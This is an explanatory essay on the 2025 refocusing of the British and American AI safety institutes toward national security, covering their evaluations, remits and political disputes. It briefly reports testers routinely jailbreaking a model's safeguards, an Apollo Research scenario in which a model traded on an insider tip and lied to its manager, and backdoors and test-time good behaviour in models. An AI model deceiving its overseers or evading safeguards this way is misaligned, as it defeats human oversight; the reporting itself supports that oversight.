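# The 2025 shift of the British and American AI safety institutes toward national security risks

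## What the British and American institutes were set up to test

The United Kingdom and the United States each have a government body that tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models for dangers to the public. Both date from November 2023 and were originally called the AI Safety Institute (AISI). The British body became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. The two governments also rewrote the remits, the published statements of which risks each body is to work on, to put cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons first. The founding documents had covered a very wide range of harms, but the model tests the two bodies published in 2024 already focused heavily on security.

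### Frontier models and how to test them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, from October 2023, gave as examples the large language models behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. President Biden's executive order on AI, from the same month, used the term "dual-use foundation model". According to the definition reproduced by CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), works in many contexts, and does well, or could easily be made to do well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The American definition included this capacity for dangerous tasks, while the British one required only that a model be highly capable, so security was part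 of the vocabulary before the American centre existed.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. The UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes four techniques. Automated question sets test a model's knowledge broadly but in little depth. In red-teaming, specialists probe a model's abilities and try to break its safeguards. In agent evaluations, the model uses software tools to pursue a goal over many steps. Uplift studies measure how much better people perform a harmful task with the model than with existing tools such as web search. *Our First Year*, the institute's November 2024 review by Ilott and Leung, compares uplift studies to randomised controlled trials, with novices or computer science undergraduates as the test subjects. These studies probably come closest to measuring what a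 government needs to know, since a model can answer microbiology questions well without helping an attacker more than a search engine would.

Pre-deployment testing means evaluating a model before its developer releases it. The best-documented example from this period is the joint British and American test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the AI company Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. According to the technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), institute staff had the model for a limited time. They first ran trial versions of the tests on a development set of tasks and read through the results for faults that might hide the model's real ability. They then corrected the prompts and test environments before running the full set.

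For agent tasks, the testers' software sent the model a description of the job and the available tools, along with a record of the steps so far. The model wrote out some reasoning and proposed a command. The software ran that command in a sealed-off virtual computer, added the result to the record and sent everything back to the model. This repeated until the model reached the goal or ran out of time.

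In US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the American testers recorded a success rate of 32.5 per cent on 40 public cybersecurity challenges, against 35 per cent for the best comparison model, a difference of one challenge. The British testers used 47 challenges, 32 of them privately developed, and the model solved 36 per cent of those at "apprentice" level, against 29 per cent for the best comparison model. The model scored well below human experts on most sets of biology questions, though it sometimes beat them when given bioinformatics software. The American team bypassed its safeguards in most cases using publicly available jailbreaks, which are inputs that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse, and the British team bypassed them routinely.

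US AISI and UK AISI warned against reading the results as a sign that the model was or was not fit for release. They also expected ordinary users, who would have more time, to find better ways to use the model and to break its safeguards.

### Why governments wanted their own testers

In 2023 the companies that built frontier models did nearly all the testing of them. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Rishi Sunak said that the country should not rely on firms "marking their own homework" while they also had reason to race each other. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British institute's founding paper, added a week later that companies' safety research had no common standard of quality and that nobody outside the companies could verify their test results.

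Sunak also said that only governments can properly assess risks to national security. The UK government explained in the founding paper that testing for such risks requires access to very sensitive knowledge. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, made a similar argument in July 2024 at a think-tank event transcribed in CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024). She pointed to what the defence and intelligence agencies know about cyber attacks and what the health, energy and homeland security departments know about biological risks.

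The argument is good, but it applies to some risks more than others. A university can measure whether a chatbot gives biased advice, but it cannot check a model's answers against classified knowledge of how weapons are made. The best reason for having a state tester was therefore also a reason for it to favour security work.

On 2 November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, governments and leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, backed voluntary collaboration on testing new models before and after release. The chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), includes societal risks, along with national security and safety, among the things to test for. According to Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023), civil society groups at the summit called on governments to prioritise regulating well-established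 harms to people's rights and daily lives. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology firms, praised the testing pledge but warned that a handful of private companies could become more dominant.

### The British founding paper

The British institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The UK government gave it three functions: evaluating advanced systems, doing basic research on AI safety, and passing information between companies, governments, researchers and the public. It would not be a regulator, take responsibility for release decisions, or declare any system "safe". The government named four areas for its early evaluations.

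Dual-use capabilities are those that can serve both legitimate work and serious harm. The government's list included cyber crime, biology, chemistry and acquiring weapons, but also persuasion and large disinformation campaigns. In early work on misuse, the institute's researchers asked a series of language models 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy had risen from about 5 per cent to 60 per cent between 2021 and 2023.

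The broadest area, societal impacts, included invasions of privacy, discrimination, biased output, manipulation, psychological effects, and damage to democracy and to trust in institutions. In February 2024, the UK AI Safety Institute described an experiment it had designed in this area. Researchers invented profiles of teenagers, had a language model play a friend, and asked it for career advice. When told that a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model suggested becoming a diplomat 93 per cent of the time. With less affluent parents, the figure fell to 13 per cent, and the model usually suggested becoming a historian.

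The institute's work on system safety and security was to cover how easily a determined person can break a model's safeguards and how exposed the model's weights (learned parameters) are to misuse. Working with the company Faculty AI, the institute found that simple prompting broke one model's safeguards immediately. More sophisticated methods took a couple of hours and needed little skill.

Loss of control means that people can no longer effectively oversee, correct or stop an AI system. The abilities to test for were deceiving human operators, self-copying, adapting to attempts at intervention, and helping to build more powerful systems. For the Bletchley summit, the research group Apollo Research put a language model in charge of a simulated trading firm's portfolio and told it that insider trading was illegal. A "colleague" then passed it an insider tip. The model traded on the tip 70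 per cent of the time and frequently lied to its manager afterwards. This was a single invented scenario, and the institute cautioned that it did not show how often models would behave this way in real use.

The founding paper placed both AI safety and AI security in scope. The UK government defined AI safety as understanding and preventing harms of every kind, whether deliberate or accidental, and whether physical, psychological, social or economic. It defined AI security much more narrowly, as protecting AI systems themselves against attack, theft and leaks. Under these definitions, a chatbot that helped a terrorist make a chemical weapon was a safety problem, so the institute could work on weapons and hacking from its first day without the word "security" in its name.

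The British institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, announced in *Third progress report* (February 2024) that its misuse testing would focus on two workstreams, chemical and biological capabilities and offensive cyber capabilities, because these could do large-scale harm if left unchecked. Disinformation campaigns, one of the dual-use risks listed at the institute's founding, were no longer a stated focus of that work. The institute kept societal impacts as a testing area and appointed the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield as research director for it.

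The first results were even narrower. In May 2024, the UK AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* described tests of publicly available models that covered cyber, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous systems, but not societal impacts. This may be partly because the government had expected societal evaluations to draw on usage data and incident reports, which hardly exist until people are using a model. By that November, the institute had evaluated 16 models. Ilott and Leung still listed effects on society among its sets of tests then, and also wrote that it focused particularly on "the gravest of risks".

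### The American strategy

The American centre grew out of Biden's executive order. The opening of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) lists fraud, bias, disinformation, the displacement of workers, weaker competition and threats to national security. Two days after the order, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* that the new body would be part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. According to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the centre would set standards for testing models and also work on the authentication of AI-generated content, algorithmic discrimination and privacy. The order's instructions on testing were narrower.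 NIST describes them as guidelines and benchmarks for capabilities that could cause harm, with cybersecurity and biosecurity as examples.

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo released the centre's strategy in May 2024, as an international AI summit opened in Seoul. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, the strategy rests on the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. Its goals were to advance the science of AI safety, spread good practice, and support the institutions and communities around AI safety. It covered individual rights and public safety as well as national security and risks to human oversight of AI. It also included work on detecting synthetic content (AI-generated text, images, sound or video).

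Even so, the centre left many everyday harms to existing regulators. Kelly explained at the CSIS event that they already had authority over, for example, a lender or an employer that used AI to make decisions about people. The centre studied the underlying frontier models. Like the British institute, it had no regulatory powers and relied on testing, research and published guidance. Its draft guidance on deliberate misuse, released a few days before the event, set out seven objectives and 21 recommended practices. It covered faked depictions of events as well as cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons.

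### Security work before 2025

On 29 August 2024 the American centre announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* refers only to "a range of risk areas", and says the centre would work closely with the British institute on feedback to the two companies.

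Two months later, Biden tied the centre more firmly to security. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), dated 24 October, made the centre the government's main point of contact with developers for voluntary testing. The centre was to lead unclassified tests for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy", a model's capacity to act without human direction. The memorandum assigned nuclear risks to the Department of Energy and gave the National Security Agency 120 days to develop classified tests of whether models could speed up cyber attacks.

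The memorandum also required the centre's tests to address discrimination, privacy, free expression and similar matters "as appropriate", and its guidance for developers to cover the use of models to harass or impersonate people. But Biden set a deadline and a minimum number of models only for security testing. Within 180 days, if companies cooperated, the centre was to test at least two unreleased frontier models for the ability to assist cyber attacks, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, act maliciously on their own, or automate the making of other models that could do these things. It was to report its findings to the president at least once a year, through the national security adviser. Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies told FedScoop that the memo took "a very, very broad view of national security", stretching from the National Science Foundation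 to the intelligence agencies.

The centre put part of the memorandum into practice on 20 November 2024 by launching the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chaired. The first members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and from the National Institutes of Health. They were to work together on new tests and risk assessments. Their subjects included nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Synthetic content was still on the international agenda that month. When the new network of national safety institutes met in San Francisco, South Korea pledged $7.2 million over four years for research on the risks of synthetic content, according to SIIA, a software industry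 association.

The joint tests with Britain mostly covered the listed security risks. The evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, published the day before the taskforce's launch, covered biology, cyber, software and AI development, and safeguards. In December the two institutes published a second evaluation, of OpenAI's o1 model, which covered biology, cyber, and software and AI development (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Neither evaluation had a domain for societal impacts.

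## How Britain rewrote its institute's remit in February 2025

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that he was renaming Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government explained the change that day in a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Kyle explained it to Parliament on 24 February in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee and a written statement. The institute's published tests already focused mainly on weapons and hacking, so the new name suited much of its work. The larger changes were a new team working on crime and a public commitment not to focus on bias.

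### The risks and partners in the press release

The government said the new name would reflect a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". Its examples were the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber attacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute had been testing for the weapons and cyber risks since its first months. Fraud and child sexual abuse were newly named priorities; the evaluation plans in the founding paper had mentioned cyber crime but neither of these.

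"Security" here covers ordinary crime as well as threats to the state. A biological attack would be rare and could kill a great many people, while fraud is common and usually does limited damage in each case, but all the examples involve a person who sets out to do harm with AI. A model could also give worse career advice to poorer teenagers, or an AI system could escape its operators' control, without anyone intending it. The press release lists neither kind of harm among the institute's priorities.

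Kyle offered some evidence for these priorities in his speech, published as *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. He said criminals had stolen $25 million using live deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people, on a video call. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, had found that reports of AI-made child sexual abuse material quadrupled in a year. He also said that models had reached PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions for the first time in 2024, and that every model the institute had tested was vulnerable to attacks on its safeguards. The question scores are weaker evidence than they seem because they do not measure uplift, which is how much a model would help someone cause harm.

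The UK government also said the institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's science organisation, to assess the risks of frontier AI. The institute would also work with the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) and draw on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the national technical authority for cyber security. Some of these relationships already existed; Hogarth, the institute's chair, spoke of a "deepening partnership" with the national security community.

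Such partners can influence what the institute tests. *Our Research Agenda*, which the AI Security Institute published after the renaming, explains that staff work with the NCSC and LASR to identify ways in which AI-driven cyber attacks could do significant harm. Staff then define the abilities a model would need for each scenario and build tests for them. In the 2023 founding paper, the UK government had planned to build its tests of societal impacts on the work of different organisations, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The press release does not mention either of these two institutes.

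In the speech, Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, "open or closed", whether or not their developers let others download them. The press release left this instruction out. Kyle had opened by citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of sudden progress, and he said that American companies had led the way in taking security risks seriously. The government would share the results with allies but could not discuss them publicly. The institute had covered openly released models since its founding and had always withheld some results, so the main change was the emphasis on where a model came from.

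The press release was also about economic growth. It announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how AI could improve public services and help scientific research. The new Sovereign AI unit, which was separate from the institute, had arranged the deal, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would keep working with the institute on evaluations. But the government was now seeking commercial and scientific benefits from a company whose models its institute tested. That gave it an interest in the company's success that it had not publicised when it founded the institute to check developers' claims independently.

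### The criminal misuse team

The only new unit announced was a criminal misuse team, which would do joint research with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The UK government said the team would study, among other subjects, how to stop abusers using AI to make images of child sexual abuse. This work would support a planned law against owning AI tools optimised to produce such images.

In one of the team's early methods, according to the AI Security Institute, staff and government partners wrote requests for technical help with various crimes. Some requests were plainly harmful, while others could have had an innocent purpose. One was for help embezzling money from a company without alerting its auditors. The researchers reworded or repeated the requests to make a large set, which they put to a range of models. Another language model then graded each reply as substantial help, insubstantial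 help or a refusal. If a high proportion of a model's replies gave substantial help, this suggested that its developer had not trained it well enough to refuse.

This test measured whether a model would comply, not whether its answer would help a criminal. The institute acknowledged that limit, and that the tests used only text and gave each model one chance to respond. It planned to add uplift studies and tests of generated audio, images and video, which matter for impersonation scams.

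In July 2025, the institute was still building its criminal misuse team. UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025) reported that it was advertising for someone to lead the work. The institute's recruitment article, *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*, also advertised for a research scientist and an engineer. It divided the work into modelling how criminals might use AI, technical research, and possible interventions. The technical research included analysing anonymised records of how people use AI models and having crime specialists play the part of offenders.

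British law banned making child abuse images in any context, so developers and charities could not directly test whether a model would produce them. In its research agenda, the institute called its work on these images an "emerging area" that it was exploring, which was more modest than the press release's description. By December 2025 it had helped shape legislation allowing authorised organisations to run such tests under strict conditions. It also published a safety protocol with the child protection organisation Thorn. *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* describes the protocol, which gave developers and model hosting services practical steps for preventing misuse.

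### Could the work stay the same without bias?

The UK government said that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In the same press release, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth said that its focus "from the start has been on security". These statements are hard to reconcile with one another and even harder to square with the institute's earlier work.

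Hogarth had good evidence for his claim. The institute's first technical blog post on its model tests, in May 2024, did not cover societal impacts, and neither did its joint tests with the American centre. Much of the evidence in Kyle's speech also came from security testing the institute had done under its old name. But Hogarth was using "security" more broadly than the founding paper, which had counted the misuse of AI for weapons as a safety issue.

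The institute had also worked on bias. Besides its career advice experiment, the UK AI Safety Institute had repeated a 2023 study of image generators by Bianchi and colleagues with a wider range of newer models. The images had improved, but the stereotypes remained. In February 2024, the institute said it was continuing to expand its tests of societal impacts, particularly effects on people's psychology and beliefs. It had also invited grant applications on societal risks, as Meyer (2025) noted in the Fortune article *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic to help transform*. Matt Clifford, who helped prepare the Bletchley summit, had told a Commons committee that its organisers regarded bias and discrimination as "dimensions of safety", according to the UK Parliament transcript.

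The statements can all be true if "focus" means the main subject of the work. Bias had never been the institute's main subject, so a promise not to focus on it required no change. But in that case the government had little reason to announce the exclusion. If the exclusion did stop the institute from continuing its bias tests, some of the work changed. The most plausible account is that most staff carried on as before under a narrower remit. Kyle's assurance was roughly right about their daily work but misleading about what the institute could take on next.

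Kyle's own wording shifted over the following days. In Munich, he said that the researchers were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination" and were not politicians. This made the exclusion sound like a defence of scientific neutrality, although testing whether a model advises rich and poor teenagers differently is ordinary measurement. In his written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said that the work "doesn't centre on" these subjects, which would leave room for a little of it. He also said that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". His letter (2025) to Chi Onwurah, the committee's chair, excluded "issues such as" bias and freedom of speech, wording that could cover other subjects too. Freedom of speech was odd to rule out, since it was not among the institute's four founding areas, where the nearest item was disinformation.

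Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was "deeply concerned" about the exclusion and that it was unclear who would now deal with the harms the government had promised to address, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". Meyer asked the government who would monitor bias instead, but had received no reply when the article appeared.

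Kyle told Onwurah in the letter that his department was dealing with bias through a grant competition, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, and through its work on AI assurance (checking that organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly). The competition was a poor substitute for the institute's tests because it paid for new ways to reduce discrimination in AI systems in four sectors, and it was nearly over. On 1 July 2025 the junior minister Feryal Clark (2025) said in a written answer about gender bias, *Artificial Intelligence*, that the department had "recently concluded" the competition after providing just over £465,000. That November another minister, Kanishka Narayan (2025), referred to it in the past tense in an answer also titled *Artificial Intelligence*, and pointed to existing equality and data protection law. Those laws may help people whom a particular system treats unfairly,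 but they do not commit the government to testing new frontier models for bias.

### Risks "from the models themselves"

Because the press release gave only examples of deliberate misuse, some readers thought the government had also abandoned loss of control as a concern. Meyer wrote that the institute no longer appeared to be focusing on the potential for "AI running amok". But Kyle said in his speech that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control. He added that losing control of advanced systems would be "catastrophic", especially in the case of artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work.

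The letter and the written statement kept part of this. In both, Kyle cited the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from misuse. He wrote that the government did not yet know the full extent of these risks but must not ignore them. In the statement, he added that the institute would be "critical to this mission".

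However, neither document mentions artificial general intelligence or calls loss of control catastrophic, and both present it as a future danger. Kyle announced a new team and a partner ministry for crime, but nothing comparable for loss of control. It therefore stayed in the remit but was less prominent than weapons, hacking or fraud. Loss of control was more visible by October 2025, when Baroness Lloyd's written answer for the government, *AI Security Institute* (2025), listed "risks from autonomous systems" beside cyber, chemical and biological risks and criminal misuse.

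### A change without legislation

Kyle could make these changes by announcement because the institute was part of his own department and had not been established by an act of Parliament. Parliament did not vote on the new remit. A written ministerial statement informed members ten days after the decision took effect, but did not require their approval. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published Kyle's letter as *Correspondence from Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025) on 12 March. The previous Conservative government had similarly set out the original remit in a policy paper that it presented to Parliament.

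In July 2024, Kyle had told Parliament in his statement *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024) that Labour would legislate to put the institute on a statutory footing and give it "a permanent remit to enhance the safety of AI". That November, Tech Monitor reported, he said the bill would also make the institute an arm's-length body, which ministers do not run directly. A minister repeated the promise of a statutory footing in the House of Lords the same month, according to Parallel Parliament's record of the debate, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). If Parliament had passed such a law before February 2025 and written the word "safety" into the remit, Kyle would probably have needed Parliament's consent to change it.

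The bill did not appear. On 31 March 2025 Clark said in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an answer on AI regulation, that the government was still refining its proposals and would consult on them "in due course". When an MP asked in July whether the institute would receive statutory powers, Clark's reply, *AI Security Institute* (2025), did not mention any. Without a statute, Kyle's assurance that the work would not change had no legal force, and a later minister could restore bias to the remit as easily as Kyle had removed it. The lack of a statute also allowed the prime minister to move the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, in July 2026, as announced in the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*.

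## How the United States rewrote its institute's remit in 2025

The American centre existed because of an executive order, which a new president can revoke without Congress. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day in office, but his administration didn't write a new remit until June. The Commerce Department then kept most of the security testing that Biden had assigned to the centre in October 2024. It left out tests of whether models can act without human direction, and added work on foreign competition and foreign regulation. In July the White House gave the centre a part in research on controlling AI systems, mainly so that the armed forces could rely on them.

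### From the January orders to the partner agreement

On 20 January 2025 Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, including the AI order. In the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), he complained about diversity programmes, "climate extremism" and regulation in general, but gave no reason specific to AI.

Trump did not immediately rescind the October 2024 memorandum, which had made the centre the lead body for unclassified security tests. He instead told the national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memorandums and recommend within 45 days which to rescind. The narrower security instructions therefore remained in force for the time being, although the broad order, which had addressed fraud, bias and lost jobs, was revoked immediately.

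Three days later Trump signed a second order, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its goal was American dominance in AI, to promote "human flourishing", economic competitiveness and national security. It required Trump's advisers to review everything that agencies had done under the revoked order, and agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of the goal. The review covered the centre because the Commerce Department had created it in response to Biden's order. The advisers also had 180 days to write an action plan.

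The second order called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Trump did not define ideological bias, but the rest of the phrase suggests he meant political views that developers build into their systems. The British institute's career advice experiment addressed a different concern by measuring whether a model treated richer and poorer teenagers differently.

Elizabeth Kelly, the centre's first director, left on 5 February. The administration's plans for the centre were still unclear, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025). Kelly wrote on LinkedIn that its mission "remains vital to the future of AI innovation". Whitford (2025), in *US AI Safety Institute head Kelly departs*, noted that her departure was not much of a surprise, since she had helped write the order Trump had just revoked.

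The new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, was less hostile to the centre's work than this might suggest. At his confirmation hearing, he praised NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI, and Fortune (2025) noted that gutting the centre would not fit well with those remarks.

The centre's outside partners saw a change of wording before the public did. More than 280 companies, universities and other organisations had joined NIST's AI Safety Institute Consortium, whose members sign a cooperative research agreement with the agency. Wired reported in March 2025 that NIST had given them a new version of the agreement without the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness". NIST's public pages on the consortium do not reproduce the March text, so the evidence for the three deletions is Wired's report. Whitford (2025) gave that report some support in April, writing in *Trump's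 US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that Trump's directive against ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists and their public partners.

NIST was slower to change its public wording. It updated its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023) on 5 June 2025, two days after Lutnick announced the centre's new name, but the page still gave the aim as a science of measurement for "trustworthy and responsible AI". By July 2026 the agency had removed "Safety" from the consortium's name and amended the agreement again. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* now gives the only description of the consortium that members may publish, which refers to "innovative and secure" AI. Members who want to publish an opinion article must send NIST the draft for clearance.

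The rewording's effect on the partners' research is hard to judge. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* noted that the agency had never published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements. Some of the unwelcome subjects also survived under a different justification. When NIST relaunched the consortium in May 2026, one of its six task groups had "Bias Effects" in its name and was to seek ways to deal with misinformation and faulty reasoning in language models. The group's partner is IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder, and its purpose is to make the models dependable enough for intelligence analysis.

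### The June 2025 statement

Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. He gave no example, and it is hard to find one in the institute's record, since it had no regulatory powers and companies could ignore its guidance.

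The trade publication CIO Dive asked the department how the new body would differ from the old one and received no immediate answer. A week later, NIST's acting director, Craig Burkhardt, told an advisory committee that the centre would remain part of the agency, according to slides from NIST (2025). The main differences are in the six functions that the department listed.

**Voluntary standards.** The centre was to write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help companies develop voluntary standards. This largely continued its work under Biden, when it had also drafted voluntary guidance. But the earlier draft had dealt with faked depictions of events as well as weapons and hacking, while the new instruction mentioned only security. Trade associations were pleased, and the Information Technology Industry Council told CIO Dive that the continued emphasis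 on voluntary testing would promote innovation and protect national security.

The centre was to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that "may pose risks to national security". The evaluations would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Biden's October 2024 memorandum had assigned the centre the same three subjects in the same order, followed by system autonomy. The U.S. Department of Commerce left out autonomy, as well as Biden's request that the tests address discrimination, privacy and free expression where appropriate.

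The words "such as" leave room for other subjects, so the department did not forbid work on autonomy. But the centre's remit now contained no instruction to test whether a model could act on its own.

**Comparing American and foreign systems.** The department wanted assessments of the capabilities of American and "adversary" systems, the adoption of foreign AI, and the state of international competition. Much of this goes beyond testing for risk. If a foreign model writes good code and many companies use it, American developers may lose business without anyone being in danger. The joint British and American tests of 2024 also compared models, but to judge how far a new model had advanced. The new remit made the relative position of countries a subject in itself, as in the centre's later evaluation of DeepSeek's models.

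The centre was to look for backdoors, other covert malicious behaviour, security flaws and "malign foreign influence" arising from the use of adversaries' AI. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a system and that stays hidden until a particular input triggers it.

Lutnick's department focused generally on demonstrable risks, but in foreign systems it treated the mere "possibility" of a backdoor as enough to justify a search. That is reasonable, because whoever plants a backdoor will try to hide it from ordinary tests. However, a model, including an American one, might also behave well during tests and badly afterwards without anyone having planted anything. The department promised to look for vulnerabilities in both American and foreign systems, but it mentioned covert behaviour only in connection with adversaries.

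The centre was to develop methods and run evaluations with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. The three departments already belonged to the TRAINS taskforce, which the centre had chaired since November 2024. The National Institutes of Health also belonged to it, but the Commerce Department did not name it among the new partners. The list was not exhaustive, so the omission may not be significant.

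The centre was also to represent American interests abroad, guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and help ensure American dominance of international AI standards. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* described this as a new international focus. Under Biden, the centre had talked to allied governments about giving companies a level playing field across countries, but it had no stated duty to oppose their laws. An article in Tech Policy Press argued that the centre now seemed interested in capture rather than collaboration, but also that it was naive to believe the earlier body had nothing to do with American dominance.

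This last duty can conflict with testing. If the centre finds a serious fault in an American model, a foreign regulator could cite the finding in support of the kind of rule that the centre has to oppose. Unlike a body that only tests models, the centre therefore has a reason to be cautious about publishing its results, though this does not mean it will hide them.

The May 2024 strategy had also covered individual rights, synthetic content and human oversight of AI. None of these appears among the six functions.

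### What the AI Action Plan added

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025, six months after Trump ordered it. The plan consists of recommendations to federal agencies, and more than a dozen of these recommendations name the centre.

On testing, the White House mostly confirmed the June remit and widened it a little. According to the copy of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) in AGORA, an online archive, the centre was to lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers. The evaluations would cover cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, a longer list than Lutnick's examples. The White House justified testing American models on the grounds that they were the most capable in the world, so any dangers in them were probably a preview of what foreign adversaries would soon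 possess. It wrote of new risks that the most powerful systems "may pose" in the near future, a looser standard than "demonstrable".

The centre also received many tasks that had little to do with testing models before release, and these were turning a small testing body into the government's general adviser on AI security. It was to help the intelligence agencies and others collect and share information about foreign frontier AI projects. It was to help American developers protect their technology from hackers and disloyal insiders, and to contribute to security standards for data centres that handle military and intelligence work. AGORA's copy includes guidance for federal agencies in general on running their own evaluations, as well as meetings at least twice a year where officials and researchers could compare methods.

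Two of the instructions concerned political content. The White House told the centre to study Chinese frontier models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate". It also told NIST, the centre's parent agency, to revise the AI Risk Management Framework by removing all references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The framework is a voluntary 2023 guide that organisations use to identify and manage the risks of their AI systems.

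CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation or disinformation, so there was nothing to delete under that part of the instruction. The White House also wanted federal agencies to buy language models only from developers who keep them "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". A commentary from the think tank Brookings compared these measures to top-down censorship.

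Kyle told the British institute not to focus on bias, while the White House removed references to one kind of bias from government guidance and addressed another through tests and purchasing rules. American officials had instructions to examine whether a Chinese model repeats party slogans, but not whether an American model gives worse advice to poorer people.

The centre did get a role in research on the control of AI. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military research, was to lead a programme with the centre and the National Science Foundation on interpretability (the study of why a model produces the outputs it does), control (methods for keeping a system's behaviour within the limits people set) and adversarial robustness (a system's resistance to inputs designed to make it fail). The case for this work, in AGORA's copy, is that developers often cannot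 explain a model's output, which makes the model hard to predict and risky to use where lives are at stake. The centre was also to help organise a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for security flaws and transparency, among other things.

Some readers thought the plan returned to AI safety, a subject the administration had stopped naming. The law firm Steptoe noted that the plan never uses the phrase "AI safety" and asked whether its sections on interpretability and control were AI safety by another name. LawAI, a research institute for law and AI, thought the plan's actions on interpretability would probably help make frontier models more secure.

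This argument has some merit, because better methods of control would reduce the risk of losing control of an AI system, whatever the reason for funding them. But the White House wanted them chiefly so that the armed forces could use AI with confidence, and the centre was only a collaborator. Such a research programme also does not require anyone to check whether a particular new model might evade its operators.

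In their introduction to the plan, Trump's advisers wrote that the government must "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI", but they did not say there which agency should do it. The plan did assign some other harms to agencies. It gave NIST and the Justice Department work on fake evidence in court, and it made the Labor Department responsible for studying AI's effect on jobs.

### "Serious" risks and "demonstrable" risks

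The British government wanted its institute to focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", and the Commerce Department wanted the centre to focus on "demonstrable" risks to national security. These criteria differ because there may be no way to produce evidence for a risk of great harm until it is too late to prevent that harm, while a small risk can be easy to demonstrate.

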